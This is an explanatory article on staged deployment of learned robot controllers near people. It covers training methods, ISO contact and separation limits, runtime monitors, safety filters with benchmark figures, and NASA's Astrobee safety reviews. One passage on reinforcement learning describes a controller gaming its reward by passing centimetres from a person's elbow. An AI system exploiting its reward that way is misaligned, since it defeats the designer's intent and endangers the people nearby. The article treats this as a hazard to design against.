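# Introducing learned robot controllers near people in stages

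## What is a learned controller, and why introduce it in stages?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into motion. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the rules for this by hand. For a learned controller, they instead choose a general mathematical form, usually a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. This method suits tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as picking a crumpled bag out of a bin or walking over rubble. It creates a problem in shared spaces, where people can come within the machine's reach while it moves, because nobody can work out how the machine will behave beside a person by inspecting the numbers in a large trained network.

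Operators therefore tend to introduce these machines in stages. A stage is a period of operation with fixed limits on place, people present, task, speed and supervision, and it ends with a decision to expand, hold or withdraw. For example, a hypothetical warehouse robot has a wheeled base and an arm, and weighs about 100 kilograms when loaded. It takes plastic boxes from shelves and carries them to packing tables. It starts work in a fenced cell, but its owner wants it to eventually work in aisles where people also walk.

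### From sensor readings to motion

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes every controller, learned or not, as a function $u = \pi(y, r)$, where $y$ is the latest measurements, $r$ is the target and $u$ is the command to the motors. Roboticists also call this function a policy. It runs many times a second, and each command changes what the sensors measure next, so an error at one step affects the next.

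A real robot usually runs several such functions at different rates. On a typical small drone, a planner picks a path about 10 times a second, while a flight controller below it corrects the motors about 200 times a second. The learned part often sits in the upper layer, where it outputs a plan or a target position, and a conventional controller underneath turns that into motor forces. *SPACE* (2026) notes that a robot often moves less than the command specifies, so even a full record of the network's outputs does not show exactly how the robot moved.

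Some controllers are simple enough to analyse on paper. Suppose the warehouse robot must stop at a mark on the floor. Let $x$ be its distance from the mark and $v$ its velocity. A hand-written rule sets the acceleration to

$$u = -k_p x - k_d v$$

so that the robot pulls back in proportion to its distance and brakes in proportion to its speed. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, work through this case. The error evolves as a mixture of terms $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ takes the two values that solve

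$$\lambda^2 + k_d \lambda + k_p = 0$$

The error decays to zero from every starting position exactly when both constants are positive, so a designer can check this before building anything. With $k_d = 0$, the robot swings back and forth across the mark forever. With $k_p = 4$ and $k_d = 5$, the two values of $\lambda$ are −1 and −4, and a robot that starts from rest has less than 1% of its original error left after five seconds.

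The proof applies to the equation, and a real robot departs from the equation when a wheel slips or a motor reaches its limit. Some conventional controllers also lack a proof. Adding a third term for accumulated error gives the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, one of the most widely used in industry. According to *On Global Regulatability of Robot Manipulators by Classical PID* (2026), it remained an open problem for several decades whether the classical version can bring a robot arm to rest from any starting position.

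The biggest robot models are networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and no calculation like the one above exists for them. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that come with model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no equations describing the machine, as "none intrinsic". If a controller learns only a correction to a known physical model, and engineers can bound the error in that correction, they can often still prove stability within that bound. Guarantees are hardest to get for controllers in which learning replaces the most engineering, and these are the ones makers most want for open-ended work.

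### Two ways to train one

In imitation learning, a person first demonstrates the task by driving the warehouse robot by remote control through several hundred pick-ups, while the robot records its sensor measurements and the person's command at each instant. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded measurement is close to the person's command. The basic version, behaviour cloning, is a form of curve fitting.

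Its characteristic failure comes from the feedback loop. If a small error brings the robot three centimetres nearer to the shelf than the demonstrator ever drove, the recordings don't cover that position, so the next command is a poorer guess and takes the robot further off course. Gammelli and colleagues describe a well-tested remedy called DAgger. The robot runs under its half-trained controller, an expert supplies the correct command for each situation it encountered, and engineers retrain the controller with those corrections added to the data. This works well across many tasks, but it requires letting the half-trained controller drive the robot.

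Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score, called the reward. The warehouse robot might earn points for each delivered box and lose them for each bump. During training, the controller tries actions, some at random, and those that score well become more likely. Designing the reward is hard because the controller can learn to earn points in ways the designer never intended. For example, if the reward penalises only bumps, the robot can learn to pass two centimetres from someone's elbow.

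Random trial is also risky near people, and Gammelli and colleagues single out robots that work closely with humans as a case where the risk of exploring is significant. Engineers usually train the controller in simulation, where collisions do no harm and many copies of the robot can practise at once, and then move the finished controller to the real machine. The controller behaves differently there than it did in the simulator, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. They narrow it by varying the simulated friction, weights and sensor noise so that the controller copes with a range of conditions. Schoellig and colleagues caution that this robustness somewhat reduces performance on the task, by an amount that is difficult to characterise in advance.

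People are probably the hardest part of a shared space to simulate. An engineer can measure the friction of a warehouse floor and copy it, but it is much harder to model a tired worker who reaches across the robot for a dropped barcode scanner. Demonstrations also lack enough examples of this kind of behavior, since few people would volunteer to walk into the robot's path several hundred times. Many of the largest robot models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which improves skill but does not supply the missing examples.

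### Words with narrow meanings

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, chiefly injury or damage to health. A loaded robot rolling down an aisle is a hazard because it could break someone's ankle. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, so the same robot carries very little risk to people while a locked fence surrounds it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. If the robot has a scanner that stops it for pedestrians, the residual risk includes hitting someone because the lens is dusty or because they stepped out from behind a shelf, closer than the robot's braking distance. Residual risk never reaches zero while the robot moves near people, so anyone who approves a stage accepts some of it.

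A safety function is a part of the machine meant to prevent or limit harm. In the warehouse robot, the scanner and brakes together provide one. When the scanner detects a person inside a set distance, the robot makes a protective stop. This puts it in a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold with little risk. For a wheeled robot, standing still with the brakes on is generally a safe state. A two-legged robot can't simply cut its power, because it would fall, possibly onto the person in danger. It may have to crouch or sit down first, and safety depends on its controller still working during those few seconds.

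The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the machine is allowed to work. Precision matters because evidence gathered under one set of conditions may have little bearing on another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example of a narrow slice of driving: urban, daytime, dry, at a junction with traffic lights, between 10 and 15 metres per second, on software version 5.2. They count driving in a different speed band as a separate slice. By that standard, "the warehouse" is too loose a domain for the robot because it leaves out the lighting, floor, people and software version.

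Authority is what the controller may do without a person or another system approving or correcting it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues against the common practice of reducing authority to a single level of autonomy. In its examples from automated laboratories, one system may plan new experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol. Neither is simply more autonomous than the other. It is more useful to ask who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions, and which limits are enforced by something outside the model. In the warehouse, the order system chooses the box, and the learned controller chooses the route and the grip. A speed limiter that the network cannot change caps the robot's speed, and a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately checked component, can override the network. The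 owner could give the controller more say over routes without changing the speed cap.

### The circle that staging has to break

The best evidence about how a learned controller behaves near people comes from running it near people, but doing that has to be justified first.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluating safety through real-world testing is slow, costly and "unsafe by definition", and that even collecting training data on dangerous situations may endanger people. They conclude that the case for a robot's safety must rest on offline evaluation, by which they mean simulation, question-and-answer tests and carefully designed hardware trials. They concede that the central challenge is making those tests trustworthy enough to support a safety claim.

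*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues the other side, that machine learning rules out most established methods for gaining assurance, and that evidence from operation therefore matters more for learned software than for older software. Both positions seem right. For an operator, this means that paper analysis is weak, offline tests are of uncertain value, and the strongest test, real operation, exposes people to unknown risks.

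Staging lets an operator gather evidence from operation while limiting people's exposure to risk. Salako and Muhammad summarise a formal version, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator contains the risk tightly at first. As safe operation accumulates, the record supports a stronger prediction about the next period, which can justify wider use.

Staging does not remove this circularity. The first move outside the fence has no record of operation near people to support it, so it has to rest on something else, such as a speed too low to injure anyone seriously or a stop that works whatever the network does. Each later stage requires extrapolation, since a thousand hours without incident around trained staff are only partial evidence that the robot will be safe around visitors. In a warehouse, the early risk falls on employees, who can at least receive training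 and a stop button, and who should be free to refuse it.

### What can widen, and in what order

Several limits can move independently: the place, the people present, the task, the speed and force, the supervision, and the number of machines.

Staging usually starts with the choice of place. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) recommends an organisation as the first setting for a learning robot, because it is bounded, its stakeholders are easy to identify, and the robot's area can grow gradually under several levels of human oversight. A warehouse fits that description far better than a shopping street. For robots that will work in public places, *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) advises testing as much as possible in the laboratory and then again at the site, because some problems appear only outside the lab.

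Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing the warehouse robot from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second divides both that energy and the braking distance by 25. The speed limit can also vary. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory soldering system in which a monitor predicts from three-dimensional scans where a collision could happen and adjusts the robot's speed accordingly. Because the monitor is itself a neural network, trusting it also requires justification.

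Twelve robots running the same software have the same weaknesses, and together they will meet any rare situation about twelve times as often as one robot would.

A plan for the warehouse robot might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Place | People within reach | Task | Top speed | Supervision | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fenced cell | None | Full boxes | 1.5 m/s | Engineer outside the fence | 1 |
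| 2 | One aisle, closed to staff | One attendant | Empty boxes | 0.3 m/s | Attendant with a stop button | 1 |
| 3 | Same aisle, open | Trained staff | Empty boxes | 0.3 m/s | Attendant with a stop button | 1 |
| 4 | Same aisle, open | Trained staff | Full boxes | 0.8 m/s | Attendant with a stop button | 1 |
| 5 | All aisles | All staff and visitors | Full boxes | 0.8 m/s | One remote supervisor | 12 |

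When the robot leaves the fence, it moves more slowly and does an easier task, because other protections have to replace the fence. Stage 3 changes only who is in the aisle, so if the number of protective stops jumps, the owner has a good idea why. Stage 5 changes four things at once, so a cautious owner would split it, but would then pay attendants for months to watch robots that rarely need them. Pressure to merge stages will come mostly from that expense.

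*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives a similar order for physical systems in general: recorded or simulated data, hardware trials with harmless materials and conservative limits, bounded tasks under expert supervision, tests with deliberate faults and disagreeing sensors, and finally unattended operation. The warehouse plan falls short of that standard because none of its five stages includes deliberately blinding a sensor. The owner would need to do that before removing the attendant in stage 5.

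### What a stage decision contains

Each stage of such a plan needs four things in writing before it begins. The first is a set of entry conditions that must already be met. For stage 3, these might be 200 hours in the closed aisle without unintended contact and a stop button that passes a test at the start of every shift. The second is the stage's limits, which are the entries in the table, the software version and the boundaries of the aisle.

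Exit evidence is the evidence a stage must produce before anyone considers the next one. Operating hours alone would be a poor choice for stage 3, because the robot could spend most of them in an empty aisle. A count of close passes between the robot and people, with the distance and speed at each, would be more relevant. The evidence then goes into a safety case, a structured argument that this robot is acceptably safe for this use in this setting. A named person then decides whether to expand, hold or withdraw.

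Conditions for withdrawal are the events that end a stage early, such as any contact with a person or a protective stop that comes too late. Fixing them in advance matters because the people who run a trial generally want it to succeed, and they can always find a reason not to count a near miss. Some conditions don't involve an incident. If the supplier sends a retrained network in the middle of stage 3, the 200 hours used to justify entering that stage were recorded with a different controller, so the robot goes back to the closed aisle until someone can show how much of the old record still applies.

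## How can harm be limited before the learned software is trusted?

When the warehouse robot first leaves its fence, the owner needs safeguards that protect people even if the network issues the worst command it can. Four kinds are common: physical limits on the machine, distance between the machine and people, a monitor that can correct the network or hand control to a simpler controller, and a conventional program that decides what the motors do while the network only proposes motions. These are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, where stronger safeguards depend on fewer conditions. A weak motor protects people even when every sensor has failed, while a program that checks proposed motions needs working sensors, an accurate model of the machine and enough time to compute.

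### Mass, speed, force and padding

A robot of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ carries kinetic energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

The loaded warehouse robot weighs 100 kilograms and has about 112 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second, but only 4.5 joules at 0.3 metres per second. If the designer sets the top speed through the motor and gearing, no command from the network can make the robot go faster.

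In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) created a class of industrial robots on this principle. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the limits for this class, Class I, as 10 kilograms of moving mass, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons of force. The maker must base these figures on what the arm can do without any safety function limiting it. Such an arm carries at most about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, and 50 newtons is below the pain threshold of every body area in the study that ISO relied on. A moving base counts towards the mass, so most mobile robots are too heavy for Class I, and the warehouse robot exceeds the mass limit by a factor of ten. Because Class I arms are weak, ISO lets makers build their safety functions to a lower standard of reliability, so a company that later mounts a dangerous tool on one may have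 to add a more reliable external stop.

Most useful robots are stronger than this. For them, ISO permits contact under a method it calls power and force limiting, which limits the force and pressure the robot may exert on each part of the body. The limits first appeared in a 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that they passed unchanged into Annex M of the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. ISO (2025) labels that annex informative, so the limits are guidance, but measurement is required. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and finds that the new main text obliges whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not. The hazard also depends on what the robot is holding, such as a sponge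 or a screwdriver, and ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a complete application can be collaborative.

ISO's contact limits are based largely on one experiment. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pressure turned into pain. Because they pressed slowly and robots usually hit people quickly, ISO separates quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. It allows at least twice as much force for transient contact.

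To turn a force ceiling into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues work through the model behind the ISO limits. The robot is a mass $m_R$, the body part is a mass $m_H$, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness $k$. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed, and by then it has stored the kinetic energy that the pair has lost. Setting that energy equal to what the spring holds at the maximum force $F_{\max}$ gives

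$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v_{\max}^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot, with an effective mass of 100 kilograms, hits a forearm. ISO gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, which includes a share of the upper arm and shoulder. With invented values of 150 newtons for the force ceiling and 40,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, the speed limit is 0.54 metres per second if the arm can swing away. If a shelf traps the arm, its effective mass $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the limit drops to 0.075 metres per second. On these figures, the 0.3 metres per second planned for the first aisle is acceptable in the open but is four times the limit beside a shelf. Halving the robot's mass would raise the limit by about 1% for a free arm and about 40% for a trapped one.

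Zanella and colleagues note that the ISO constraints do not explicitly cover clamping, and they recommend the stricter calculation wherever a body part cannot move. The model also leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after the impact unless something cuts their power.

Padding helps because it softens the contact and spreads it over a larger area. Where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. The Astrobee robots that fly inside the International Space Station carry bumpers to soften collisions. A sharp object concentrates the contact on a smaller area, so if the warehouse robot picks up a box cutter left in a bin, a speed limit calculated for plastic boxes no longer protects anyone. The network selects what the robot grips, so the owner has to control what is in the bins.

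The force limits are uncertain. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 allows no stress beyond the onset of pain and no injury, even a slight one. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the ISO values, so a robot that stays within them could still hurt some people. Very few volunteers had even minor bruises after going on to the most pain they could bear, which took more force than ISO allows. The limits therefore seem better at preventing injury than at preventing pain. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports newer limits based on impact tests. The insurers' researchers have sent these limits to the standards committees for the next revision.

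These numbers are for healthy adults at work. ISO limits the standard to workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so the numbers should not be applied to a child in a shop. They also don't cover injuries from a fall, such as when a gentle push sends someone down a staircase.

### Keeping people at a distance

A fence lets an untrusted network run at full speed, as in stage 1 of the warehouse plan. It protects people if it can withstand the robot, opening the gate stops the robot, and nobody is inside when the robot starts. The third condition can fail during ordinary work, such as when a technician steps behind a rack to fetch a tool and a colleague restarts the cell. ISO has separate requirements for people trapped inside and for unexpected restarts.

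Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a boundary that moves with the robot. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must stop before it can touch that person. ISO/TS 15066, in the extract reproduced on the website Certifico, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part. This distance can be fixed or vary with speed. In the 2025 standard, the annex on this distance is binding, unlike the annex on contact limits.

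The distance is a sum:

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + d_b + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's walking speed and $v_r$ is the robot's speed. The reaction time $t_r$ runs from when the person appears to when the brakes engage, $t_b$ is the braking time, and $d_b$ is the braking distance. The intrusion allowance $C$ is how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it. $Z$ allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

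Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.4 seconds. In that half second, the person covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking, at an average of half a metre per second. Allowances of 0.35 metres bring the total to 1.45 metres.

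More than half of that is the person's own movement, so slow detection is expensive. Every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres, because both parties keep moving. With the same brakes and allowances, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.13 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.93 m | 1.35 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.45 m | 1.97 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.79 m | 3.51 m |

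A robot's reaction time can grow without any part breaking. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal from Amazon Robotics, includes a scenario in which a zone designed for 20 robots holds 50, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 1 metre per second, that adds 0.41 metres to the distance the robot needs to stop. If the boundary was set for the shorter delay, the robot will stop too late, and nothing will have reported a fault.

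Stepped speed limits need checking against the same sum. Negri proposes a maximum of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. A robot with the brakes assumed above could obey those limits while travelling at 1 metre per second, 1.2 metres from someone, even though its protective distance is 1.45 metres. Negri also proposes that the robot always stay more than its braking distance away from people, but braking distance doesn't include how far the person walks.

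The larger weakness is that the sensor may miss a person entirely, since the formula only covers what happens after detection. In one of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds and someone steps into the gap. In another, the network that recognises people fails to recognise staff in yellow vests because its training data did not prepare it for them. In a third, new lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm. These are design scenarios, not field results, but they show why it matters whether the protective stop depends on a learned detector or on a scanner that reacts to any solid object.

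A scanner that reacts to every object will also stop the robot for a dangling strap. Even without false alarms, the robot would stop often, because nobody can keep 1.45 metres away from it in a 2-metre aisle. Owners can combine distance limits while the robot moves quickly with contact limits once it has slowed to a very low speed. Otherwise, staff frustrated by the stops have a reason to look for ways to bypass the sensor.

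### Handing control to a simpler controller

Distance rules protect people by stopping the robot. If the owner wants it to keep working when the learned controller goes wrong, the robot needs another controller. In the Simplex architecture, a runtime monitor watches the learned controller while it drives, and a conventional fallback controller can take over. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the learned controller. When Astrobee's operators tried a learned component, the robot could likewise switch to its baseline controller.

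The switching rule concerns the future. Engineers first work out the set of recoverable states, meaning all combinations of position and speed from which the fallback can reach a safe state without harm on the way. In every cycle the monitor then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the robot's position and speed.
2. It works out everywhere the robot could be one cycle later if it carries out the network's command, including the worst case for errors.
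3. If all of those states are recoverable, the command goes through.
4. If any of them is not, the fallback takes over immediately.

A robot approaching a packing table at 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second, needs 0.2 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the fallback earlier than that, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the network could speed the robot up between checks. If the robot accelerated at, say, 1 metre per second squared, it would cover 0.105 metres between checks and reach 1.1 metres per second, from which it needs another 0.242 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the robot is about 0.35 metres from the table. If it switches at 0.1 metres, the robot hits the table at 0.7 metres per second even if the fallback brakes correctly.

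The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned software. Negri's list of unsafe actions includes a robot starting to move again while a person is still 0.8 metres away, because the network's confidence has recovered. The usual remedy is to require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away, which also prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The arrangement depends on a fallback that is safe in the current situation. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. A controller that took the liquid into account needed 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. The quick stop suits an empty container, while the gentle one has to begin earlier, so a monitor that doesn't know what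 the robot is carrying will have the wrong set of recoverable states. For robots that fall when the power is cut, it is hard to find any safe fallback.

Tsai and colleagues add that a planner, a monitor and a controller can each work as designed while all three rely on the same outdated picture of the room. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or blind spot defeats several protections at once. A second controller does not protect a person whom neither controller can detect. The takeover command can also get lost. Negri's scenarios include radio interference that blocks an emergency stop command. The proposed fix is to have the robot acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and to repeat the command up to three times if it does not.

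### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor either accepts the network's command or discards it. A safety filter changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe. Most current filters for learned robots use a control barrier function, which is a number $h$ that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, state the condition that the filter enforces:

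$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and, in the simplest version, $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out. In the worst permitted case it decays as $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. At each step a solver finds the command $u$ closest to the network's command $u_{\text{net}}$ that satisfies the condition:

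$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{net}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

In one dimension, let $d$ be the distance in metres from the warehouse robot to a standing person. The robot must stay at least half a metre away, so the margin is $h = d - 0.5$. If the robot moves towards the person at speed $u$, the margin shrinks at that speed, and the condition becomes $u \le \alpha h$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ per second and the network outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second. At a distance of 1.5 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, so the filter changes nothing. At 0.9 metres the filter cuts the speed to 0.4 metres per second, and at 0.6 metres to 0.1.

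If the person now walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the margin shrinks at $u + 1.6$, so the robot needs $u \le h - 1.6$. At a distance of 1.5 metres, it must reverse at 0.6 metres per second or more, and faster still as the person comes closer. If a shelf blocks its way or it cannot reverse fast enough, no command satisfies the inequality, and the designer must have chosen in advance what the robot does. The example also assumes that the robot reaches each new speed instantly. On a wet floor it does not, so the margin can run out even if every command satisfies the inequality.

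### How filters have performed on learned policies

In two 2026 studies, researchers added filters to π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Both studies used simulated table-top scenes from the SafeLIBERO benchmark, which places obstacles near the objects the arm has to move. Wilkinson and colleagues covered the whole arm, and anything in its grip, with sample points and ran 1,600 episodes. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tested six conditions, five with a moving obstacle.

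| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Wilkinson and colleagues** | | |
| Episodes with a collision | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 52.1% |
| **Agarwal** | | |
| Episodes with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the scenes and the definitions of a collision differ. Agarwal counted an episode as a collision if the obstacle moved more than a millimetre. When only recorded contact between robot and obstacle is counted, the collision rates are 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it.

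With Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, the robot had about a third as many collisions as with an earlier filter that guarded only the gripper, but it did not complete more tasks safely. On the tasks that varied the object to pick up, the policy finished 49.5% of episodes without a filter and 39% with one. Some of these failures happened because the arm was trying to reach something the filter blocked it from touching. When the filter did not cover the object in the gripper, the share of collision-free episodes fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

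Agarwal traced part of the remaining collisions to outdated information about the obstacle's position. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, the arm disturbed it in 30.3% of episodes when the filter kept using the obstacle's starting position, and in 22.4% when a camera tracked it. The rate was still 18.4% when the simulator supplied the true position and shape, so better cameras alone would not have prevented most of the collisions. In six of 624 episodes, the filter guarded the wrong object because the model that names the hazard chose a plausible but incorrect one. When no command satisfied the constraints, the software carried out the network's original command, which is a very dangerous default for a robot near people.

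Tests on hardware are much smaller. In Agarwal's, a person carried a bottle or box across the path of a real arm. With the filter, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes and completed its task in 11. Without it, the arm touched the object in 11 of 16 and completed its task in 13. Wilkinson and colleagues ran a larger arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. In one continuous trial, the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks and the safety margin stayed positive throughout. They acknowledge that the filter cannot protect an obstacle the sensors never observe, and that avoiding a fast enough obstacle can require speeds the arm cannot reach.

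Agarwal's simulated obstacles moved at 50 millimetres per second, about one thirtieth of walking pace, and the hardware trials were small, so there is little evidence yet on how such filters work around people who move normally. The filters clearly reduce collisions, and an owner could use one to have fewer protective stops. But the main reason for believing that the attendant in the aisle is safe has to be the low speed and the independent stop, because collisions still happen in 9% to 27% of episodes with a filter.

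### Letting the network only propose

A filter corrects commands one at a time, which can go wrong even when each correction is sensible. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that small changes add up until the arm is no longer following the network's original plan. They therefore treat the network's output as a plan. The network supplies the next 16 steps about ten times a second, and a conventional solver running 150 times a second follows that path as closely as it can without relaxing the safety constraints.

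The same pattern works over longer stretches. The warehouse robot's network might propose a series of positions $\hat{x}_t$ leading to the packing table. The solver looks for a motion near it:

$$\min_{x,\,u} \; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \quad u_t \in U, \quad x_t \in S, \quad v_N = 0$$

Here $f$ is a model of how the robot moves, $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out, and $S$ is the set of positions far enough from people and shelves. The last condition requires every accepted plan to end with the robot standing still, so if the solver finds no new plan in the next cycle, the robot stops by following the rest of the old one. The old plan may no longer be safe, however, if someone has since stepped into the space where the robot would stop.

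The network controls more here than under the other restrictions, because it selects where the robot goes and what it picks up. The solver can guarantee only the constraints someone has written, and only as far as $f$ and the map are accurate. The solver can also leave the robot stuck. Wilkinson and colleagues saw needless failures when the arm had to take a long detour but the network kept outputting the blocked direct path.

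Some of the constraints depend on what the robot has been asked to do, so applying them again relies on learned software. A robot fetching a box has to touch it and avoid everything else, so the solver needs to know which object is the target. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the policy's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image it is using. If the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters that received the true state of the scene preserved task performance and safety more reliably than filters that worked from images and language, which still had high collision rates on two of the tasks.

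A distance constraint can miss some harms. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a household robot has to move a lamp whose cord runs through the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. They also cite 30 trials on a four-legged robot of CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images. CORE enforced correct boundaries reliably, and its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place. This is a reason for an owner to choose a first task with few hidden connections between objects. An owner can write a fairly complete list of constraints for carrying empty plastic boxes along one aisle, but writing one for a kitchen is much harder.

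## How did learned controllers come to fly beside astronauts?

NASA has flown small robots called Astrobees inside the International Space Station since 2019. Each is a cube about 30 centimetres across that carries cameras and researchers' experiments and moves by blowing air through twelve nozzles. In February and May 2025, two research teams used Astrobees to test neural networks in flight. Nobody had proved that either network would behave safely, but this wasn't required because NASA's engineers had decided years earlier that the crew's safety would not depend on the robot's software.

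Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues explain in *Astrobee* that astronaut time is the space station's scarcest resource, and that a typical session with the previous robots, SPHERES, took about four hours of it. So Astrobee had to be able to leave its dock, work and recharge without an astronaut nearby. Operators on the ground watch every flight, but their radio link to the station regularly drops for anything from a few seconds to tens of minutes, so they can't be relied on to stop a robot in time.

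### What the station requires before anything flies

NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) bases the number of safety controls a piece of equipment needs on how much harm it could do. A critical hazard could cause the loss of a major part of the station, or an injury that needs a crewmate's medical help or a flight surgeon's advice. The designer must provide two controls so that no single failure or operator error can cause such harm. A catastrophic hazard could kill or disable someone, or destroy the station. It requires three controls, so that no combination of two failures or errors can cause the harm. A system's failure tolerance is the number of failures it can suffer before a given harm becomes possible.

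Two controls count separately only if no single credible failure, event or environment can defeat both. Two programs that took the robot's position from the same camera would therefore count as one control. This rule guards against the common-cause failures described earlier.

Some parts, such as pressure vessels, cannot sensibly be duplicated. For these, NASA accepts "design for minimum risk", in which the designer shows that the part exceeds the required strength by a set margin. NASA also ranks the ways to control a hazard. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, then add automatic safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and crew training last.

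NASA's *Safety Review Process* (2015) sets out how a panel checks all this while the equipment is still being designed:

| Phase | State of the design | What the panel and the developer settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early development | Which hazards and rules are likely to apply |
| I | Preliminary | Every hazard, its causes and the proposed controls |
| II | Detailed | Whether the design includes the controls, and how to verify each one |
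| III | Final | The results of verification, and a log of any checks still open |

The main document is the hazard report, which lists a hazard's causes, the controls on each cause and the evidence that the controls work. For critical and catastrophic hazards, the project manager and the panel's chair both sign it. The chair may sign before all the checks are complete, but NASA withholds approval to fly until they are, except for checks that can only happen when the crew switches the equipment on in orbit. If the equipment does not meet a rule, the station programme itself must accept the added risk in writing.

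This process suits equipment that stops changing once the panel has approved it. NASA requires modified equipment to be reassessed, and a change to an approved hazard control can send the equipment back through the full set of reviews. If Astrobee's software had been one of those controls, any researcher who rewrote part of it could have triggered a full new set of reviews.

### Keeping software out of the safety argument

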